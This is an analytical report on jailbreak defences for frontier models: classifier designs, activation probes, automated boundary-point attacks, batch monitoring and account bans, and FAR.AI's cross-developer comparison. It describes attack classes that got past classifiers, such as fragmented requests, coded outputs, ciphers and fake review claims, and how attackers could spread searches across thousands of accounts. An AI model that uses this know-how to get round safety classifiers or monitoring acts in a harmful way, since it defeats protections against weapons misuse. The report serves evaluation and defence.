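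Anthropic expected to adjust its classifiers within one to ten days, but to need weeks or months when an attack exposed a fundamental weakness that called for new defences or a new architecture. It predicted that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. This prediction was about how quickly people would find jailbreaks and how quickly Anthropic would patch them, and was not based on measurements of the released system.

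### What government testers found in 2025

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute tested several versions of the classifiers before and after release. Anthropic gave them far more help than an ordinary attacker would have. It provided unprotected, partially protected and fully protected models so they could develop an attack on an easy target and refine it on harder ones. It also gave them details of the architecture, lists of known weaknesses and direct access to the classifiers' scores.

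Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses the testers found. Text that falsely claimed a person had already reviewed it could mislead the classifiers, and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) states that the company has patched this. The testers also used ciphers and split harmful text into innocent-looking fragments, and Anthropic responded by improving its detection and filtering.

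The testers also developed a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges in a form that Anthropic's standard detection missed. Anthropic writes that, instead of only patching the jailbreak, it decided to "fundamentally restructure our safeguard architecture to address the underlying vulnerability class", which this report calls a rebuild.

Anthropic did not describe the new architecture, say when it came into use or publish measurements of its effect. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits the government work with concrete security improvements at both companies but adds no technical detail. CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, was one of the testers, so its statement confirms that the collaboration had results but is not independent evidence about the redesign. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with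 US, UK governments* went further than Anthropic, reporting that the jailbreak was so severe that the company restructured its entire safeguard architecture.

Anthropic has not said that this restructuring in 2025 was the system it presented in 2026. A connection is plausible, since the 2026 system is also designed to catch coded exchanges, and Cunningham and colleagues thank both institutes for attacking versions of it. The 2025 change may have been an early version of the later system or a separate measure that Anthropic has never described.

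### Reading the request and the answer together

Further testing of the first-generation classifiers exposed two kinds of attack that still worked. One kind, which Anthropic calls reconstruction attacks, scatters a harmful request through harmless-looking material for the model to reassemble. The other, output obfuscation, makes the model disguise its answer, for example by replacing the names of dangerous chemicals with innocent words.

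Both kinds exploit the old design's use of separate classifiers for inputs and outputs. Suppose someone persuades the publisher's chatbot to answer questions about an unpublished novel in the form of a recipe, with each ingredient standing for a character. The output classifier receives only the recipe. The input classifier receives only a long request with an odd instruction about ingredients, and has to predict how the chatbot will respond. Each half of the exchange looks fairly harmless, and neither classifier can compare the two.

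If Anthropic had trained the output classifier to block that recipe, the attacker could have switched to gardening tips or weather reports. The exchange classifier processes both the user's request for characters disguised as ingredients and the answer, so it can detect what the salt means. Like the old output classifier, it scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway, so it doesn't have to predict from the request alone whether the answer will be harmful.

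The exchange classifier can still miss a code that only the guarded model understands. In Anthropic's tests, it also used 50% more compute than the two old classifiers combined, and it ran on every exchange, even though almost all were harmless.

### A cheap first stage

Anthropic reduced the computation its safeguards needed with a cascade, in which a small classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger, more accurate classifier. In the version Anthropic finally adopted, the first stage passes on about 5.5% of all traffic, and the whole system refuses about 0.05% of all traffic.

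If the first stage uses almost no compute, running the second stage on only 5.5% of the traffic takes about one eighteenth of the compute needed to run it on all of it. Anthropic's saving was larger, presumably because it also made the whole process more efficient and used a second classifier that needed less compute.

A cascade gives less protection than two classifiers that can each block an attack independently, because an attack that the first stage doesn't flag never reaches the second. If the first stage misses 2% of attacks, the cascade misses at least 2%, however good the second stage is. The first stage therefore has to use very little compute but rarely miss an attack, and a small external classifier was not the best choice for that.

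### What activation probes add

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The model normally discards these after use. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight it learned in training and adds the results to get a score.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that running a probe on every layer of one mid-sized open model takes about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier, with four billion parameters, takes about eight billion operations per token, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

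A simple probe gives too many false alarms because a single word can push the score up. Cunningham and colleagues therefore trained it on the average score over the last 16 tokens. Suppose a negative score means harmless and a positive score means harmful. If 15 tokens score −4 and one alarming word scores +6, the average is about −3.4, and the probe doesn't flag the text. If all 16 tokens score +2, the average is +2, and the probe flags it. In live use, a running average serves the same purpose and requires the system to store only one number.

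They also changed how the probe learns from its mistakes. Each training example has a single label for the whole exchange, but a harmful answer may start with a harmless paragraph. If a harmless answer starts with the same paragraph, ordinary training pulls the probe towards calling that paragraph 50% likely to be harmful. To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues gave the error at each token *t* the weight

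*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ/*τ*) / Σₛ exp(*z*ₛ/*τ*),

where *z*ₜ is the averaged score at that token, the sum runs over all the tokens *s* in the exchange, and *τ* is a constant that they set to 1. A token that scores +2 then counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −4. The harmless opening hardly affects training, while a confident false alarm brings a heavy penalty. That suits a system in which one high score can end an answer.

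The researchers compared the probe with separate classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they hadn't used in training. All the classifiers had the same refusal rate on a public collection of ordinary conversations. The probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks, which was almost as good as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and better than one about a third of that size. Using fewer of the model's layers made the probe worse. It also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, which is a good reason not to let it refuse requests by itself.

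Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier gave the best results. This pair beat a pair of separate classifiers that used more compute, probably because the probe tends to make different errors from the Haiku classifier. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each pair on the same data they used to test it, which usually makes results look a little better than they are. But giving the probe and the classifier equal weight worked almost as well, so the effect is probably small.

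In the final system, the probe scores every exchange. If the score passes a threshold, the Haiku classifier scores the exchange too, and the system adds 55% of the probe's score to 45% of the classifier's. If the system refused any total above zero, a probe score of +1 and a classifier score of −3 would total −0.8, and the user would get an answer. With a classifier score of +2 instead, the total would be 1.45 and the system would refuse.

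Anthropic argues that probes are also harder to fool, because an attacker can shape a model's words more easily than its internal activity. The tests on the small open model Vicuna give some reason to doubt this, since an automated search found prompts that got past a probe every time. That result may not carry over to Anthropic's probe, which is more elaborate and guards a model whose activations outsiders can't see. But the claim needs testing against attackers who set out to defeat the probe.

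### The four designs compared

Cunningham and colleagues compare their own version of the old system with the three designs that followed. They count an attack as a serious vulnerability if it gets passing answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

| Design | Computing cost of the classifiers (old system = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-team attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
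|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier roughly halved both the vulnerabilities and the refusals, but used one and a half times as much compute. The cascade kept those gains with less than a fifth of the exchange classifier's compute, and adding the probe cut compute to about an eighth of the cascade's.

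The cost column covers only the classifiers. If the old classifiers added about 24% to the cost of running the model, as the 2025 version did, the exchange classifier would have added about 36%, the cascade about 7% and the final system less than 1%. The last figure agrees with Anthropic's estimate of roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4.

Refusals rose again in the last step, from 0.036% to 0.050%. Anthropic still announced an 87% drop, which compares the final system with the 0.38% from early 2025. Compared with the old system in the table, the drop is about 32%. Anthropic also described the 0.05% as refusals of harmless requests, but in the paper it is the share of all traffic that the system refused. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so the false-positive rate should be a little lower.

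Anthropic measured the 0.05% figure over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, in what the paper calls a shadow deployment. The term normally means that a system scores real conversations without acting on them. The figure gives a fair idea of how many conversations the system would interrupt overall, but not of how often it would interrupt virologists.

Anthropic deals with part of that problem by exempting some users from the classifiers after checking them individually or through their employers. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), one large life sciences company can use up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users also have them. Government customers with US security clearances can also use Claude without the classifiers on isolated networks.

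### How much the tests establish

In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, red-teamers found one serious vulnerability in the final system and no universal jailbreak.

One vulnerability is very little to base a rate on. If the final system were exactly as easy to break as the old one, red-teamers would have found 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. If it were only as hard to break as the exchange classifier, the chance of finding one or none would have been about 48%. The figures therefore give moderate support to the claim that the final system is better than the old one, and almost none to the claim that the probe made it harder to break than the exchange classifier. The evidence is weaker than these calculations suggest, because they treat the earlier rates as exact and every attempt as independent.

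The number of vulnerabilities per attempt is also an imperfect measure of safety. Red-teamers averaged almost two attempts a minute, so many attempts must have been small variations on the previous one. Thousands of trivial variations lower the rate without making the system any safer.

The test conditions also changed. For the last two designs, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave red-teamers practice questions with marking guides, and raised the top reward to $35,000. These changes should have made successful attacks more likely. But Anthropic also cut the rewards for methods that worked on fewer questions, which may have discouraged people from reporting attacks that passed on six or seven, which count as serious vulnerabilities in the table. The net effect is unclear.

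Anthropic designed the system, chose the questions, paid the red-teamers and wrote the marking rules. The paper appeared at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, but peer reviewers don't normally repeat months of red-teaming. The tests covered only CBRN weapons, so they provide no evidence about the separate cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic later built for Fable 5.

By February 2026, Anthropic had repeatedly changed its classifiers to make them cheaper or harder to get past, so results for one version are only a rough guide to the next. Anthropic says it generally runs a dedicated bug bounty before a significant change. Its standing bounty programme uses eight questions about biology, has averaged more than 100 active participants a month since May 2025, and pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak.

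CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes the result as the first time Anthropic's approach had led to no universal jailbreaks, but notes that narrower ones still turned up. A month later, the AI Security Institute had developed its automated attack, a kind of attack that the 1,736 hours of red-teaming did not cover. The classifiers judge one exchange at a time, so offline monitoring is the layer best placed to notice an attacker making thousands of attempts. Anthropic reported that same month that it had given offline monitoring lower priority because it had not found the results useful enough to act on.

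## Automated attacks and monitoring across many requests

In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that an automated method had produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers for about $330 in queries and against OpenAI's GPT-5 input classifier for about $210.

These prices exclude most of the work. The accompanying research paper, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026), reports that the method took months to develop. A researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with help from the institute. The search took 660,000 queries on Anthropic's system and 800,000 on OpenAI's, and the institute sent them from accounts exempt from bans. On standard accounts, so many blocked requests would probably have led to a ban. The team also needed a separate jailbreak,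 found by a person, to get past the models' refusal training.

Within those limits, the result is well supported. Both companies reproduced the attack with the institute, and Anthropic confirmed that it would have met the bar for a universal jailbreak in its bug bounty. The November 2025 tests used questions about biological misuse on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Davies and colleagues cite the early 2025 design when they describe Anthropic's classifiers, so the result is not direct evidence about the later version with an activation probe.

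Anthropic built its classifiers mainly to stop people with modest skills and budgets, who would struggle to develop such a method. But the months of development are needed only once. Someone who obtained working code could run the search again for a few hundred dollars, and account bans would then be the main obstacle. The institute has not published the code or the attack text, and it left out parts of the method.

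### Why better classifiers may not be enough

The institute argues that no single patch would stop its method, because the method is a procedure for finding jailbreaks and an attacker can run it again after each patch. If each patch took the developer three days and each new search cost the attacker $330, the developer could patch for years without making the attacker give up. Davies and colleagues add that the method exploits basic properties of classifiers that learn from examples, and that different companies' classifiers share these properties.

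The institute is making a judgement about difficulty, not claiming that better classifiers are useless. Davies and colleagues expect some defences within a single exchange to make the search slower and more complicated. A longer search would also produce more blocked requests for the developer to notice.

Their main recommendation is batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many requests or accounts. Adding it to safeguards that judge one exchange at a time means rebuilding them, not just patching them.

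### What the monitoring pools

Suppose someone wants the publisher's chatbot to name a murderer, and sends 2,000 slightly different versions of the question from 200 accounts. The classifier blocks nearly all of them. Each account gets about ten blocks, which an ordinary reader could trigger by accident, so no account stands out. A batch-level monitor compares the accounts and finds 200 of them sending almost the same question and getting blocked.

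A monitor can compare requests with little computation by reducing each one to a set of short fingerprints. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes an earlier system, Blacklight, that computes fingerprints from overlapping stretches of each input, so similar inputs share many fingerprints. According to the paper, harmless inputs can also look alike, such as successive stills from a security camera. The same is true of requests from a business that sends a chatbot the same template 10,000 times a day. Similarity is therefore better evidence of an attack when the classifier has also blocked many of the requests.

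Developers can also link accounts by other traces. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the company identified three rival AI developers that were using fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. The evidence included IP addresses, shared payment methods and synchronized activity across accounts.

Patterns in the meaning of requests are harder to detect. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes OpenAI's example of someone asking about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Neither request would necessarily trigger a block, so a monitor has to detect the plan that connects them. Monitors can do badly at this even within one conversation. In tests on six models, *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) found that a monitor that added up signs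 of harm over a conversation missed 88% of successful jailbreaks and flagged 15% of conversations in which no jailbreak succeeded. Pooling more conversations would not help a monitor that detects no signs of harm in any of them.

### From an alarm to a closed account

An automated flag usually leads to further review before anyone loses access. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, staff cannot read business customers' stored conversations by default. If an automated system flags a conversation, one of a small set of approved reviewers can read it, and a log that reviewers can't alter records the access. Anthropic can then warn the user, or suspend or close the account. OpenAI also lists "Actor Level Enforcement" among GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards, separately from the monitor that checks conversations.

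Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 for violations of every kind, including use from unsupported countries. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of those appealed. Some wrongly banned users presumably never appealed, so the error rate can't be reliably calculated from these figures.

Monitoring across many requests is much better at catching the search for a jailbreak than its later use, because the search produces a huge number of blocks and a finished jailbreak produces few or none. Someone who has completed the search can open a new account and ask 50 questions without setting off the classifier. The developer therefore has to close the attacker's accounts before the search succeeds. If the search has already succeeded, the developer can still review stored requests, work out what the attacker found and retrain the classifier to block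 it.

### How many accounts a search would use up

Suppose the classifier blocks half of the 660,000 queries, and the developer closes any account after 100 blocks. The search would produce 330,000 blocks and use up about 3,300 accounts. At an assumed $2 each, the accounts would cost $6,600, or 20 times as much as the queries.

The table shows how the number changes under stricter rules. In the last row, the developer has linked the accounts in groups of 50 and closes a whole group when its members reach a combined 100 blocks.

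| Rule for closing accounts | 660,000 queries | 800,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 100 blocks on one account | 3,300 accounts | 4,000 accounts |
| 20 blocks on one account | 16,500 accounts | 20,000 accounts |
| 100 blocks across 50 linked accounts | 165,000 accounts | 200,000 accounts |

These numbers depend heavily on the share of queries the classifier blocks. If it blocked only a tenth of the 660,000 queries, the attacker would lose 660 accounts under the first rule.

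A lone novice would struggle to open 3,300 accounts, but organised groups can open far more. The three campaigns to copy Claude used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. One resale network ran over 20,000 accounts at once, replaced those that Anthropic banned, and made the copying harder to detect by mixing it with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic caught the largest campaign while it was still running, but that campaign totalled over 13 million exchanges, about 20 times as many as the jailbreak search needed. A developer would have to respond much faster to catch a jailbreak search in time, although the search's high rate of blocked requests should make it easier to notice than copying, which mostly uses permitted requests.

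*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) also treats an attacker's ability to use multiple accounts as a weakness of monitoring by user, but notes that switching accounts costs money and may look unusual. It cites a spying campaign that Anthropic disrupted partly by banning the accounts involved. The attackers had split their work into requests that each looked plausible.

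Stricter rules also catch more honest users. If a classifier wrongly blocks 0.05% of a user's requests, that user would reach 100 blocks after about 200,000 requests. But one of Anthropic's retrained classifiers wrongly blocked about a fifth of a set of advanced biology questions. At that rate, a biologist who asks ten such questions a day would reach 20 blocks in ten working days and 100 in 50. Counting only recent blocks would help, as would exempting biologists whose identity the developer has checked. Closing a resold or shared account can also cut off people who had no part in the attack.

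### Keeping the data

Counting blocked requests takes only a running total, but comparing requests or investigating an alarm requires their text. Anthropic had agreements with many businesses to keep none of their text. In June 2026 it began requiring 30 days' retention for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even for these businesses, because some attacks can be detected only by looking across many requests. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires otherwise.

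A 30-day window is long enough to reveal a large search. Even if an attacker spread 660,000 queries evenly over a year, about 54,000 would fall within any 30 days. But an attacker who needs only a few dozen requests over several months could escape notice.

In a June statement reproduced by IT-Online, Anthropic described the requirement as a change that "carries real costs for us with customers". The company aimed to make universal jailbreaks expensive to produce and to quickly shut down any that succeeded.

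The public evidence that retention works comes from Anthropic itself. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the company's document of that name, reports that attackers used stolen accounts or access keys against the customers who owned them. Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests. The misuse cases in Anthropic's September threat report (Anthropic, 2026) involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The report included no cases on Fable or Mythos, which could mean that the safeguards deterred attackers or that Anthropic missed some cases.

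### Customers who won't allow retention

Banks, hospitals and law firms often can't let a supplier keep their data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announces a system for them that stores the data in the customer's own cloud account. Automated monitors check recent traffic there and send any alarm to the customer, with no need for Anthropic staff to review it. This works well when someone has stolen a customer's access key. It is weaker if the customer is the attacker, or if the attack is spread across several customers whose data is stored separately.

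The new system was due to reach customers in phases from autumn 2026. Until then, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and its successors 5.1 and 5.2 with zero retention for their own internal applications. The real-time classifiers and account enforcement still apply, but Anthropic gives up some of its ability to compare requests over time. Because Anthropic has approved these organisations, the risk is probably smaller than with anonymous users.

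OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) previewed a different arrangement, "Private Safety Processing", which looks for repeated probing and for accounts that work together. The data stays on the customer's systems, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI receives an alarm's category and severity, but not the text, and can use them to decide on enforcement. A malicious customer therefore can't simply ignore the alarm, but OpenAI can't read the conversation to check whether the alarm was false unless the customer shares it. At the time, OpenAI was testing the system with early customers and promised to release technical details in September.

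### Searches the developer can't see

An attacker can also develop a jailbreak elsewhere, for instance against an open model with a similar classifier, and bring only the result to the monitored service. The developer would then see few of the failed attempts, which makes monitoring for signs of a jailbreak search much less useful. This approach is less reliable for the attacker, because jailbreaks often fail to transfer between companies' systems and adapting one would trigger some blocks.

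Monitoring also fails when a developer forgets to turn it on. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic did not use its biological classifiers to block content on the platforms where outside contractors rate its models' answers. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, about 50,000 people had some 133 million exchanges there, and the setting that turned off blocking also turned off the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the conversations it still had and found no evidence of concerning misuse. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic learned from an outside tip of a separate breach on the same platforms, in which contractors obtained an access key and used models outside their assigned work.

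### What the companies changed, and who has checked

Anthropic and OpenAI received the institute's findings at least six weeks before publication. The institute says that both companies then developed measures specifically against the automated attack, and that it is working with them to test and improve their defences. Its announcement doesn't describe the measures or include any results, so outsiders can't tell how much more a search would now cost.

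Anthropic's June statement adds that the US government, the institute and private testers attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before release without finding a universal jailbreak. The statement doesn't say whether the testers tried the automated method or whether Anthropic could ban their accounts, and both matter for judging the monitoring.

A staff member of METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking the monitoring that Anthropic applies to its own internal use of Claude. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the tester found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has fixed some of them. That monitoring looks mainly for misbehaviour by the models, so the test doesn't measure how quickly Anthropic would notice a customer searching for a jailbreak.

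## OpenAI's repairs and an independent comparison of four developers

OpenAI has mostly patched the jailbreaks that testers reported, but with GPT-5.6 in July 2026 it also changed the design of its safeguards. Government testers still found universal jailbreaks in that model before launch. The research group FAR.AI also compared four developers' models in July 2026 and found no universal jailbreak in OpenAI's, but it used only fixed techniques, most of them adapted from public sources.

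### Repairs to ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code for its user. OpenAI had no firm evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as if it could as a precaution. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, gives figures for each layer of safeguards. On hard prompts from red-teamers with relevant doctorates, the model's training alone led it to answer safely 88% of the time.

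The next layer is OpenAI's two-stage check. A fast filter picks out biology content, and a reasoning model then sorts that content into risk categories. OpenAI tested the second stage on examples chosen to be difficult, including jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version. It caught 84% of the dangerous answers, and about a third of its flags were mistakes. The first stage caught 96% of biology content in a sample that resembled ordinary traffic. If it did equally well on the difficult examples, and the two stages' misses were unrelated, together they would catch about 80% of the dangerous answers (0.96 × 0.84).

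According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan*, 16 researchers with biosafety-relevant doctorates submitted 110 attacks on ChatGPT agent, and 16 of the attacks exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. The article also reports that red teams found seven universal exploits.

The UK's AI Security Institute attacked OpenAI's biological safeguards from May 2025 until OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes the arrangement. OpenAI let the institute use unreleased prototypes and models without some of their guardrails, let it read the monitors' reasoning, and turned off account bans. The two teams met about once a week. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked again.

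The institute filed more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI gave its classifiers extra training, corrected the way it enforced its policies and fixed product settings that had let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation. The extra training was a patch. The settings fixes were presumably patches too. Although they brought new content under moderation, OpenAI presents the faults as configuration errors, which suggests that the design already covered that content.

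The institute tested in rounds, so it could attack repaired versions. It concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end, finding a universal attack on the full system took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, which would probably have got an ordinary attacker banned. In its account, OpenAI doesn't state how many hours these late attacks took or whether the institute retested every fix.

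*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a commentary on the system card, points out that once OpenAI had fixed the flaws testers found, nobody could tell how hard it was to find new ones. The institute's conclusion partly answers this complaint. It suggests that finding new flaws had become harder, but without a number it's impossible to say by how much. Davies, whose team did the testing, still counted OpenAI's models among those his team had broken.

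After a model's release, OpenAI staff routinely look for jailbreaks in social media, production traffic and a bug bounty, check that they can reproduce each one, patch the automated systems and decide whether the model needs retraining. OpenAI assumes that a biological attacker would have to use the model for weeks or months, so a patch in the first few days would interrupt the project. This reasoning is weaker in cybersecurity, because an attacker can use a working exploit the day they get it.

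CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found two conventional security holes in ChatGPT agent and combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent. This could let an outsider control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites, and it worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the holes within one business day. Holes in ordinary software are usually easier to find and close than a classifier's blind spot, which has no single faulty line of code to correct.

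OpenAI also announced a trusted access programme alongside ChatGPT agent. Vetted customers in fields such as biodefence would get detailed answers to dual-use questions, but the system would still block help with weapons. This is a rebuild, and it means strict blocking for everyone else does less harm to legitimate research, because researchers who need detailed answers have another way to get them.

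### Cyber jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

The institute turned to cybersecurity with the next models. Its testers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak produced prohibited content on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. The jailbreak also worked in agentic settings, where the model carries out a task over many turns.

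OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 in three sizes, the largest of which is Sol. The security company Penligent, summarising OpenAI's system card, reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours. The jailbreaks worked for long tasks such as searching for vulnerabilities and developing exploits. They did not appear to reduce the model's performance on public hacking benchmarks, unlike the jailbreaks that had cut a Claude model's science scores by a third or more.

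OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and mitigated them before release. By that description, the fixes were patches, and the institute expected further red-teaming to find similar methods.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also reports that Sol and the mid-sized Terra run with new activation classifiers, which read the model's internal signals and can stop an unsafe answer partway. These classifiers change the design of the safeguards, so they are a rebuild, as is OpenAI's plan to reserve the most sensitive cyber and biological functions for trusted defenders, whose requests can look the same as criminals'. But if the public version has the same underlying abilities, its classifiers have to enforce the restriction, and a universal jailbreak could get past them.

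OpenAI also reports that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. It acknowledges that some of the extra blocks fall on harmless work, and lets users retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. It is unclear how much of the increase comes from the new classifiers and how much from stricter settings, so the increase as a whole can't be classified as a patch or a rebuild.

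Sol itself doesn't seem harder to jailbreak than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. The two performed about equally well when OpenAI tested them without their production safeguards. Any improvement in the finished product therefore has to come mostly from those safeguards.

OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours, equivalent to running one A100 processor for 80 years, on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. It plans to continue these searches after release. It also released Sol in phases, partly because benchmarks can't capture every way people might use the model or combine it with other tools.

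### How FAR.AI compared four developers

These results are hard to compare with Anthropic's because each developer mostly tests its own models in its own way. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them. FAR.AI, a Berkeley nonprofit, tried to supply such a method.

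In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) attacked Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's (formerly xAI's) Grok 4.5. They started with 67 basic techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. They adapted these instead of copying them because developers tend to block the exact wording of widely shared prompts, but the idea behind a prompt often still works.

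The techniques combine in more than 100 million ways, so the researchers tested a sample of 1,000 random combinations and another 500 put together by an experienced red-teamer. They tried these on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half the requests were technical and harmful in themselves, and half stated a harmful aim openly.

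To save money, they tested each combination in three stages. A combination first had to work on four of eight requests in a field, then on 12 of another 24. Those that passed both stages were tested on all 72 requests and counted as universal if they worked on at least 75%, or 54. As in Anthropic's tests, a "universal" jailbreak is one that works on many requests within one field.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
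|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

More than three-quarters of the expert's combinations were universal against Grok, compared with about 6% of the random ones. The expert's combinations weren't tailored to any particular model. Across fields and models, they did best where the random ones did, so the expert was mainly exploiting the same weak points more efficiently.

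The expert found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models, though they had found ten in biology for Grok 4.3, the version before Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, the expert found at least as many for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3. This would fit SpaceXAI having strengthened only its biological safeguards, but the comparison can't show what the company changed.

A monthly ranking by the security vendor F5, *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap* (2026), also put Fable 5 at the top for security and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. FAR.AI tests unreleased models for many developers, so it has working ties with some of the companies it ranks. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, it says its red-teaming of GPT-5 contributed to fixes at OpenAI.

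### What the prices mean

The $58 and $278 are averages, calculated by dividing the money spent on random search by the number of jailbreaks found. An attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimated what a careful attacker would spend to find a first universal jailbreak and confirm that it was reliable.

They assumed that this attacker screens each combination on eight requests and runs the survivors on 103 in total. If a share *s* of combinations passes the screen, the average number of requests per combination is

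8 + *s* × (103 − 8).

If one in ten passes, the attacker needs 17.5 requests instead of 103. The calculation multiplies this number by the price of a request and by the number of combinations the attacker expects to try. It also adjusts for near-duplicates, because ten variations on one idea are less of a weakness than ten separate ideas.

By this method, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok, depending on the field, and $307 to $581 for Gemini, with biology excluded for both. The statement that both models broke for under $300 is therefore true only of the averages. The two methods also give different results for Grok's weakest field. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), lists cyber as the cheapest at $24, while under the second method cyber is the most expensive of the four and chemistry the cheapest. The announcement also claims that $58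 bought an attack that worked "across every domain we tested", but this contradicts the absence of any universal jailbreak in biology.

All these prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. They cover the cost of requests but not accounts lost to bans, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. The models' ranking stayed the same when the researchers varied their assumptions.

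The $14,000 for the two strongest models is a minimum, calculated from failed attempts instead. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the success rate is, with 95% confidence, no more than about three in 1,000. An attacker would then have to try at least about 333 combinations on average to find one that works, at an estimated cost of $14,200. This minimum depends on how many combinations FAR.AI tested. If it had tried 10,000 without success, the same formula would have given about $142,000. Because the minimum is the same for Fable 5 and Sol, it can't show which of them is harder to break.

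### What "held" leaves open

Fable 5 and Sol withstood static attacks, in which the attacker writes everything in advance. Timm and colleagues left out dynamic attacks, which adjust to the model's responses, because they cost too much to run at this scale. The automated search that the AI Security Institute used against GPT-5's input classifier is dynamic, so a model could pass FAR.AI's test and still be vulnerable to that kind of search.

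The results for GPT-5.5 depended heavily on the choice of attack. FAR.AI also ran its combinations on that model and found no universal jailbreak in any field, but the institute's experts had found one that worked on every cyber query they tried. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol differed in the same way, although OpenAI had mitigated the reported attacks before FAR.AI tested it. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites a universal jailbreak of Sol as evidence that even the most advanced models remain vulnerable. Gleave runs FAR.AI.

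The tests also used plain conversations, with no agent tools. A method that fails on a single question might still succeed over a long hacking task, which is where the institute's jailbreaks worked.

The automatic marking may have hidden some jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues compared it with human judgements of 600 answers and found that it wrongly counted only 2.3% of failed attacks as successes, but missed 23.6% of successful ones. In biology it missed a third. If a biology jailbreak worked on all 72 requests and the marking missed a third of those successes, it would record only 48, below the 54 needed. The misses can't have been spread that evenly, since ten biology jailbreaks against Grok 4.3 reached 54. Even so, the clean result in biology is less certain than the others.

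Marking errors are less likely to explain the results at Anthropic and OpenAI. Reviewers read 100 attempts on each of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and judged after a second look that none had succeeded.

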